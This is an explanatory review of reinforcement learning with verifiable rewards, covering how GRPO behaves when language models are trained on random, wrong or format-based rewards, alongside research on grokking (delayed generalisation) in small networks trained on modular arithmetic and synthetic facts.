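# Random and spurious rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and delayed generalisation (grokking)

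## Background: how language models are trained with rewards, and what grokking is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes rewarded answers more probable. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that RLVR improved one model's mathematics score even when the rewards were random. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. It gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

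Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is when a network starts to do well on examples it never saw in training long after it has fitted its training examples. Usually a network generalises while it is learning the training examples or not at all. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on part of a modular arithmetic table. It fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest of the table.

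In both random-reward training and grokking, a model's score rises when there seems to be nothing left to learn from the training signal. A reward decided by a coin toss carries no information about which answer is right, and a network that already gets every training example right seems to have no mistakes left to correct. The similarity may be superficial, and judging it requires knowing precisely what each kind of training does. Scale also matters, because nearly all the evidence on random rewards comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, while the network in the first grokking experiment had about 400,000.

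### From raw text to a model that answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected, task-focused data, added 100 billion more, chosen to improve coding, mathematics and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this data. A final stage trained the models to handle long documents. The team published the data and the checkpoints (copies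 of the model saved during training), so outsiders can find out what data a model was trained on before reinforcement learning began. Qwen's developers publish the finished model without its training data.

These stages produce a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany, then Italy, because lists of questions look like that. An instruction-tuned model, which is further trained on pairs of instructions and responses, outputs the answer, Paris.

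RLVR usually comes after instruction tuning, but it can also start directly from a base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained one branch of Olmo 3 that way so that researchers could study how the pre-training data affects the outcome. The starting point matters when interpreting results, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but still lose marks if it keeps writing after the answer or uses a format the checker cannot parse. Part of any early gain may therefore come from learning to stop after the answer and format it correctly.

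### RLVR, one question at a time

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

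*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of Shao's co-authors, quotes a question from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The problem is to find the degree of the polynomial 4 + 5x³ + 100 + 2πx⁴ + √10x⁴ + 9. The answer is 4.

The trainer gives this question to the model and has it write several complete answers, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities. Suppose there are four rollouts, with final answers 4, 3, 5 and 4. The checker compares each final answer with the stored one and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. It ignores the reasoning, so a rollout that reached 4 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the rewarded rollouts more probable and the tokens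 of the others less probable. The trainer repeats the process on new questions with the slightly changed model.

The model learns only from text it generates itself, not from worked solutions supplied to it. The reward only determines which parts of that text become more or less likely.

### The GRPO update

Most of the experiments on random rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model under training. Older algorithms trained a second network to estimate how well the model was likely to do on a question. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

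$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage.

For the four rollouts above, the mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gets ±0.87, which changes only the scale.) If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the other three would have had −0.58 each, so a correct rollout is reinforced more strongly when it is the only one in its group.

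If all four rewards are equal, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then teaches nothing, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact statement. Leaving aside two parts of the algorithm that come below (clipping and the KL penalty), the update for a group with k rewarded rollouts is

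$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more probable, s̄₋ is the same for the unrewarded ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The size of the step therefore depends on how evenly the group splits between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, with σ reaching its maximum of 0.5 when the split is even.

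This formula does not depend on where the rewards came from. If coin tosses had given rewards to the rollouts ending in 3 and 5, the algorithm would have pushed the model towards them with exactly the same arithmetic. Random rewards also rarely produce a unanimous group, which would give no update. Bay and Yearick give the chance of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single rollout earns a reward. With eight rollouts, that is under 1 per cent for a fair coin, and about 66 per cent for a correct checker on a question that the model solves one time in twenty. Random rewards therefore push the model on nearly every question, though the push has no built-in relation to the right answer.

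### The clipped objective

Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first of them, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO allows for this with an objective, a quantity that each update tries to increase:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{m_{i,t}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{G\,L_i}\Big], \qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

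The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters and 𝔼 for an average over questions and their groups of rollouts. Rollout i is L_i tokens long, t indexes its tokens, and dividing by G and L_i turns the two sums into averages. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability the current model gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the rollout. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the trainer sets. The min function then takes the lesser of the two products, which is m_{i,t}, the contribution of a single token. D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Lambert notes that many recent RLVR set-ups leave the penalty out.

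Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once the ratio ρ has passed a set limit. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective becomes flat when ρ exceeds 1 + ε, so the token contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens when ρ falls below 1 − ε. Clipping does not pull the probability back within the limits, and a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction.

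*DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with the usual setting of ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 has an upper limit of 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which never applies because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The effect of clipping depends on the number of updates per batch. At the first update the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update for each round of rollouts, so clipping never took effect. *DAPO* made sixteen, so clipping could affect all but the first.

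### Four kinds of reward

A ground-truth reward, the ordinary case, is given when the final answer is correct. A noisy reward is meant to work the same way but is sometimes wrong, for instance because the checker rejects 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Both the number of errors and their pattern matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, identifies the structure of the errors as one of the factors that determine how training responds. A model can learn to exploit errors that recur on one type of answer, but not errors that occur at random.

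Shao and colleagues define spurious rewards as those with little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer. Interconnects describes two from their experiments. The model received one for any answer containing the typesetting command that draws a box around a result, whatever was in the box, and the other only for wrong answers.

A random reward is a spurious reward assigned by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a fair coin toss, independent of both the question and the answer. Some experiments use a biased coin. If the coin never gives a reward, all the answers in each group receive zero, so the model does not change.

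In a simple case, ground-truth, noisy and random rewards can be placed on one scale. Suppose a checker's verdict is flipped at random with probability e. A correct answer then earns the reward with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, a difference of 1 − 2e. The reward is ground-truth at e = 0, noisy at 0.1, and at 0.5 it is a fair coin flip, unrelated to correctness. Above 0.5, wrong answers earn the reward more often than correct ones. A reward for boxing the answer isn't on this scale because it depends on format rather than correctness, and a model that learns to box its answers more reliably may score better for that reason alone.

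### Tests, scores and luck

Three mathematics tests recur in this research. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. AMC questions come from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, and AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder exam for students who do well in the AMC. Each AIME paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers, and there are two papers a year, so "AIME 2024" means 30 questions. The results table in *Olmo 3* illustrates the gap in difficulty: Qwen 2.5 32B, a general model from 2024, scores 80.2 per cent on MATH and 15.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Newer models of that size score close to the maximum on MATH, with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B reaching 96.2 per cent.

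The simplest score is single-answer accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right with one answer each. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a question one time in twenty has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so pass@k can be high even when single-answer accuracy is low. When training raises single-answer accuracy but does not change pass@k at a large k, the most likely explanation is that the model now more often gives correct answers that it could already find.

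Scores on small tests are noisy. One question is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 on AIME 2024. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the statistical error from the limited number of questions is roughly 2 points on MATH-500 and 9 on AIME 2024. *DAPO* ran its AIME evaluation 32 times and reported the average, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the error from having only 30 questions.

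It also doesn't help with luck in the training itself. A run's seed is the number that determines its chance events, such as the order of the questions and the tokens the model samples. Under random rewards, the seed also determines the coin tosses and therefore which rollouts gain probability, so two runs that differ only in their seeds reinforce different rollouts from the first question onwards. A single run therefore provides very little evidence. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used 32 seeds per condition in one of their experiments. With that many runs, the choice of summary also matters, because the best of 32 can look impressive when the average has barely changed.

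### What counts as grokking

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) describe grokking as a model reaching perfect or near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples long after it does so on the training examples. Recognising it requires the training and held-out performance curves from the same run. These must show that the network fitted its training examples, that its performance on unseen examples then stayed poor for a long stretch of further training, and that this performance later rose.

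"Long" has no fixed value here, but the conditions still rule out many cases. A sudden jump in test accuracy is not grokking if training accuracy jumps at the same time, because the network has just learned something quickly. A steady rise in test accuracy throughout training is not grokking either, because test accuracy never stays poor for a long period. A test curve alone is not enough to identify grokking, since it does not show when the network fitted the training examples.

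The definition of grokking suits a small network that trains on a fixed table of examples thousands of times. It is harder to apply to large language models. In pre-training, a model may see most passages only once or a few times, so it is not obvious when it has fitted them. RLVR supplies no target text to fit, and the nearest equivalent is a training reward close to its maximum while accuracy on unseen questions remains low. If a fair coin decides each reward, the average reward stays near one half throughout training, whatever the model writes. It never approaches the maximum, so the rewards cannot be used to classify a late rise in test scores as grokking.

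## 2022 to 2024: delayed generalisation in small networks

### Filling in an arithmetic table

Power and colleagues built their training data from complete tables of operations on two symbols. Most of the tables held arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Others held the results of combining two reorderings of five objects. The network received each number or reordering as an abstract symbol with no internal structure, so it could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations that contained it. It trained on some of the equations in a table and was tested on the rest.

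The network had two layers and was a transformer, the type of network that language models use. In the million-step run described earlier, it trained on half of the roughly 9,300 division equations. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed until step 100,000, where a step is one update of the parameters. For much of that time, its loss on the unseen equations, a measure of error that is largest for confident wrong answers, increased.

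The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For the reorderings, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, which compounds to a factor of roughly five to eight across that range. The time needed to fit the training examples changed far less. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

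Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, helped more than anything else the team tried. It more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Power and colleagues left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. That run has been hard to reconcile with theories that treat weight decay as the cause of delayed generalisation. Long training does not always lead to generalisation. On one cubic polynomial modulo 97, the network failed to generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

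### Hidden progress before the jump

Evidence from modular addition counts against the idea that a network whose test accuracy stays flat for 100,000 steps and then climbs has found the right method by luck. Beren Millidge suggested something like this in 2022, describing training as a random walk among all the parameter settings that fit the training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 steps. They then worked out from its parameters how the trained network adds.

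It adds by rotation. The network represents a number a as an angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for several whole numbers k called frequencies, and holds the cosine and sine of each angle. If u is the angle for the first input, a, and v the angle for the second, b, the middle layers combine their cosines and sines with a standard trigonometric identity,

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\,\cos v-\sin u\,\sin v$$

and with the matching identity for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. The last layer then scores every candidate answer c:

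$$\mathrm{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The α_k are positive weights, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. When c = 17, a + b − c equals 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 has a cosine of 0.998. But its cosine is negative at frequencies 35 and 52, and with equal weights its five cosines add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

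Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. When they kept only the components at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other components had been slightly harmful. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss substantially.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks reduce multiplication to addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication had looked harder to explain because researchers had found no clear pattern. They had looked for frequencies in the numbers themselves instead of in the exponents.

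Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track its development through training. Restricted loss is the error when the output contains only the five key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on rotation.

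The network memorised the training data for the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network had therefore built the rotation method gradually, rather than finding it by luck, before test accuracy changed. Test accuracy jumped between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Computing excluded and restricted loss requires the frequencies of the finished network, so a trainer cannot use them to predict when the jump will come, or whether it will come at all.

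### Why generalisation comes late

In most explanations, the network finds a memorising solution first and a generalising one later. These explanations differ on what causes the transition.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, pointed to the weight norm, the overall size of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares). In their account a network generalises well only within a band of moderate norms, but it can fit the training data at any norm above that band. A network that starts with large parameters finds a memorising solution near its starting point, and there the training error is so small that it hardly changes the parameters any more. Weight decay then slowly shrinks them. If the norm starts at w₀ and shrinks at a rate γ, it reaches the right size w_c after a time

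$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

so halving the weight decay should double the delay. In a transformer trained on modular addition, this inverse relation held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

Networks trained in the normal way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, do not grok, but Liu and colleagues made one do so by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial parameters. On modular addition, they almost eliminated the delay by starting with smaller parameters and holding the norm constant. Grokking was weaker with film reviews. A network with initial parameters six times the usual size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump.

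This leaves open why the generalising solution should have the smaller norm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reason. It describes the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorises examples and one that applies the rule. Each circuit contributes to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. The memorising circuit has to store more with every new example, but the rule circuit does not. The rule circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The delay arises because the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule.

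Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict an effect that nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell from perfect to near zero, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had predicted. They also looked for networks that settled on a mixture of the two circuits near the threshold. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, one of them at 83 per cent accuracy. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them.

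Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking made a successful advance prediction, which is strong evidence for it, but the mechanism relies on weight decay. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, so they accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has some built-in tendency with a similar effect.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, pressed on this gap. They trained a small network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. Their explanation concerns the way the network learns. In "lazy" training, its output stays close to a linear approximation around the initial parameters w₀:

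$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient term works as a fixed set of features of the input x. Lazy training can change only how much each feature counts, which may be enough to fit the training examples without capturing the rule. Feature learning changes the features themselves, and if it begins late, generalisation also comes late.

The idea is easy to test because a single multiplier on the network's output controls how lazy the training is. Raising the multiplier lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The idea also covers the *Omnigrok* results, because large initial parameters make training lazy too. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) gives a proof of a similar two-stage pattern, though only for large initial parameters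 combined with small weight decay.

It remained unclear why Power's division run generalised without weight decay, while Nanda's networks never did so without weight decay or a substitute for it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced such failures to rounding errors. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by multiplying all its logits by a constant. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give the right answer a probability of 0.73, and doubling them to 4 and 2 raises this to 0.88 without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that this kind of scaling dominates the updates once the network has fitted its training examples, and they attribute the delay to it. Eventually the correct logit exceeds the others by so much that rounding removes the others from the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic,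 for instance, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and learning stops.

Networks memorise smaller training sets more easily, so they reach this point sooner, sometimes before they begin to generalise. That fits the contrast between Power's run on half a table and Nanda's on 30 per cent. Kumar's example avoided the problem because it used a squared-error loss, which does not convert logits into probabilities.

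Prieto and colleagues then changed the conversion so that it grew linearly with large logits instead of exponentially. Networks that had been stuck at chance now grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose. Removing the scaling component from every update made networks generalise quickly, without first going through a long period of memorising. Encoding each number as a random string of 14 bits, instead of giving it its own input unit, also removed the delay. It made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Miller and colleagues instead produced grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. They also found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical methods that don't need a neural network.

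These results show that delayed generalisation does not require a falling weight norm, and they suggest that nothing about modular arithmetic itself causes the delay. In all of them, the network memorises its examples easily but learns the rule slowly, and something keeps changing the network after it has fitted the examples. Weight decay is a reliable way to keep the network changing, but not the only one.

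### How long the delay lasts

The estimate from *Omnigrok* has since become a theorem, at least for training with weight decay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived matching upper and lower bounds:

$$T_{\mathrm{grok}}-T_{\mathrm{mem}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{eff}}}\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{post}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

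The network memorises its examples by step T_mem and generalises at step T_grok. The fraction is the squared weight norm at memorisation divided by the squared norm after grokking. Training shrinks the parameters at a rate γ_eff, which is at least the learning rate (the size of each update) times the weight decay, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a squared norm that falls by a factor of 7.5, the expression comes to about 2,000 steps. Because of the logarithm, even a much larger drop in the norm adds only modestly to this.

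Across 293 runs, the inverse relation with weight decay accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the delay, and the inverse relation with learning rate for 92 per cent. On sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few bits of a long string, the norm rose during training instead of falling, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay, as the theory requires. When the team used the law to predict the delay from the moment of memorisation, their predictions were off by 34.6 per cent on average, which is accurate enough to budget a training run.

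The law does not cover grokking without weight decay. It also has no separate term for the size of the training set, which had a large effect in Power's experiments and can enter only through the norms or the unspecified constant. Grokking also depends on the training algorithm. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, produced grokking at settings where plain stochastic gradient descent failed completely.

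Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found that generalisation can be delayed even without weight decay or hidden layers. Their model computes w·x + b and assigns inputs to one of two classes by the sign of the result. When a boundary can separate the classes completely, the length of the vector w keeps growing during training, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates. If most of these belong to one class, they move b away from its best value, which displaces the boundary and lowers test accuracy. The boundary's position depends on b divided by the length of w, so the displacement shrinks as w grows, but very slowly. If b stays constant, halving the displacement requires doubling the logarithm of the number of steps, for example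 by going from 1,000 steps to about 1,000,000. The training process alone can therefore delay generalisation, though delay in larger networks may have a different cause.

### Training on wrong labels

The experiments so far trained on correct answers whenever the aim was to generalise. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced some of those answers with random ones. In one example, they trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, with random labels on 35 per cent of them. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong labels and still learned the rule. It reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, where the wrong labels counted as correct, and nearly 100 per cent on the unseen pairs, which were scored against the true answers.

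With enough weight decay, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training and test sets, and then stopped reproducing the wrong labels it had memorised. It gave the true sum for those pairs instead, so training accuracy dropped to about 65 per cent while test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Even stronger weight decay shrank the parameters until accuracy collapsed on both sets.

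Different neurons applied the rule and memorised the labels. The weights of the neurons that applied the rule rose and fell regularly, mostly at one frequency, as in the rotation method, while those of the memorising neurons had no such pattern. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from the network trained without weight decay, starting with the least regular. The network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but remained accurate on unseen pairs. When they started with the most regular neurons instead, it stopped applying the rule but still reproduced the memorised labels.

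The network can recover the rule because the errors have no pattern. Roughly two-thirds of the labels agree with addition, while the random ones are spread across 97 possible answers, and no simple alternative rule fits them. With very heavy corruption or too little data, the network memorised everything and did no better than chance on unseen pairs. Varma and colleagues used completely random labels because they wanted networks that could only memorise.

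Doshi's experiment is most like rewarding a model with a checker that is sometimes wrong. Rewarding it by a fair coin flip is more like Varma's completely random labels, which contain no rule to recover. These comparisons are loose, because the networks started from random parameters, while a language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Still, grokking under noisy supervision is no precedent for learning a rule from a signal that carries no information about it.

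### From arithmetic to facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied delayed generalisation on a task closer to language. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch, with about 57 million parameters excluding token embeddings, on randomly generated, linked facts. A single fact links two entities, such as a person and that person's spouse. A two-step fact combines two single facts, for example to give the birth year of a person's spouse. They trained the model on all the single facts and some of the two-step ones, and tested whether it could complete the other two-step facts without writing out the intermediate step.

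With 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen two-step facts never exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints and found that the model at first linked each two-step question straight to its answer. Its upper layers learned only during the long delay to look up the second fact using the result of the first.

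The delay depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in the training set. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 per cent on unseen facts before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the relative timing. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for a critical data distribution rather than a critical dataset size.

The conflict with Varma's theory is smaller than it looks. Suppose there are A single facts and the ratio of inferred facts to single facts is 7.2. Memorising everything requires storing 8.2A facts, while the chaining method requires at most 2A, one copy of the single facts for each step. Adding entities increases both numbers in proportion, so the relative storage needed stays the same. In modular addition, extra examples increase the storage needed for memorising but not for the rule. The explanation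 based on efficiency therefore still holds, but the number of examples is a good proxy for efficiency only in some tasks.

Wang and colleagues also found a limit to the model's generalisation. They kept 5 per cent of the single facts out of all two-step training examples, and accuracy on two-step questions built from these facts was still zero after 2 million training steps. The upper layers had stored only facts that served as a second step during training, so the model could not retrieve the excluded facts there. The model did generalise when comparing entities, for instance by age. It retrieved both facts in parallel in its lower layers, and after grokking it could compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a training comparison. Whether prolonged training leads to generalisation therefore depends on the kind of solution the network learns.

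All these networks were trained from scratch. By 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear grokking in large language models. They suspected that pre-training makes grokking less likely because a pre-trained model already has good representations. Later reports of grokking in full-size models are based on different kinds of measurement.

### What produces, shortens or removes the delay

| Condition | Effect on the delay | Evidence |
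|---|---|---|
| Training set barely large enough to generalise | Long delay | Power and colleagues |
| Much larger training set | Little or no delay | Power and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues |
| More weight decay | Shorter delay, roughly in inverse proportion; too much ruins training | Liu and colleagues; Truong and colleagues; Doshi and colleagues |
| Large initial parameters or a large output multiplier | Creates or lengthens the delay | Liu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
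| Small initial parameters with a constant norm, or a small output multiplier | Removes most or all of the delay | Liu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
| Small training set, no weight decay, standard loss | No generalisation, because rounding stops learning | Prieto and colleagues |
| Updates that cannot simply scale up the logits | Removes the delay | Prieto and colleagues |
| Compact input encoding | Removes the delay | Prieto and colleagues |
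| Irrelevant input dimensions | Creates a delay | Miller and colleagues |
| More two-step facts per single fact | Shortens the delay, then removes it | Wang and colleagues |

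## May and June 2025: random and wrong rewards raise a model's mathematics scores

The networks in Doshi's experiment learned to add from the correct labels, even though a third of their labels were random. In May 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a language model could improve even when its rewards had nothing to do with correctness. Other teams had recently found that Qwen's mathematics models improved after RLVR on a single question, or on questions without stored answers. Shao's group tested increasingly poor rewards to find out when training would stop helping.

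### One model and five rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics questions with known answers. At each step, the model generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions. They split these 1,024 rollouts across eight updates of 128 each, so clipping could take effect. They did not use a KL penalty. A run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs.

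They compared the usual ground-truth reward with four others, all worth 1 or 0. For the majority-vote reward, they had the model answer each question 64 times before training and used the most common answer as the label, whether or not it was right. Rollouts that matched this label earned the reward.

The incorrect-label experiment used only questions on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded only rollouts that gave that answer. This selection also shifted training towards questions the model tends to get wrong. The inverted reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) is broader because it goes to every wrong answer.

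Any rollout with a boxed answer received the format reward, and Qwen's default prompt already asks for a boxed answer. Each rollout had a 50% chance of receiving the random reward, regardless of its content.

Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, with one answer per question. The table gives its gains in percentage points.

| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
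| Ground truth | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

By step 300, random rewards had produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. They worked more slowly than the other rewards, most of which raised the score substantially within 50 steps. The format-reward model was well ahead of the random-reward model at step 150 and well behind it at step 300, so the ranking of these two depends on when training stops. The figures that Interconnects published in May also had format (19.8 points) ahead of random (15.8). The ranking is therefore unreliable, but in every version of the results, each of the five rewards adds more than 13 points.

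Random rewards also raised the score in repeat runs with different seeds, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved too, though with random rewards it took more than 100 steps and gained only 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues describe a similar pattern on AMC for the 7B model, but the AMC gains in their text match the MATH-500 gains to the decimal, which is probably a copying error.

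The model gained 15 to 20 points with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, after an initial period of fluctuation that varied in length. With a probability of zero, it did not change, as expected. The result at 0.001 is the strangest, because only 1.6 per cent of groups contain a rewarded rollout. That is about one question in each batch of 64, and the other questions contribute nothing. The rewarded rollout in such a group has an advantage of about 3.9, and the other fifteen have −0.26 each.

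GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalises answers with below-average rewards. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. On average, the rewards push a correct rollout in neither direction, so the share of rewarded answers that are right can't explain the higher scores. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping caused them.

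They had two guesses about why the incorrect-label reward, which does depend on the model's answer, raises scores. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a rollout that reaches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. The reward may also work partly as a format reward, since a rollout can match a label only if the checker can find its final answer.

### Older and newer exam questions

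The gains were much smaller on recent questions. On AIME 2024, the 7B model gained 15.3 points with ground-truth rewards, 10.3 with format rewards, and 10.2 with either incorrect labels or random rewards. On AIME 2025, ground-truth rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The organisers wrote the 2025 questions after every model in the study had been released, so no model could have seen them in training.

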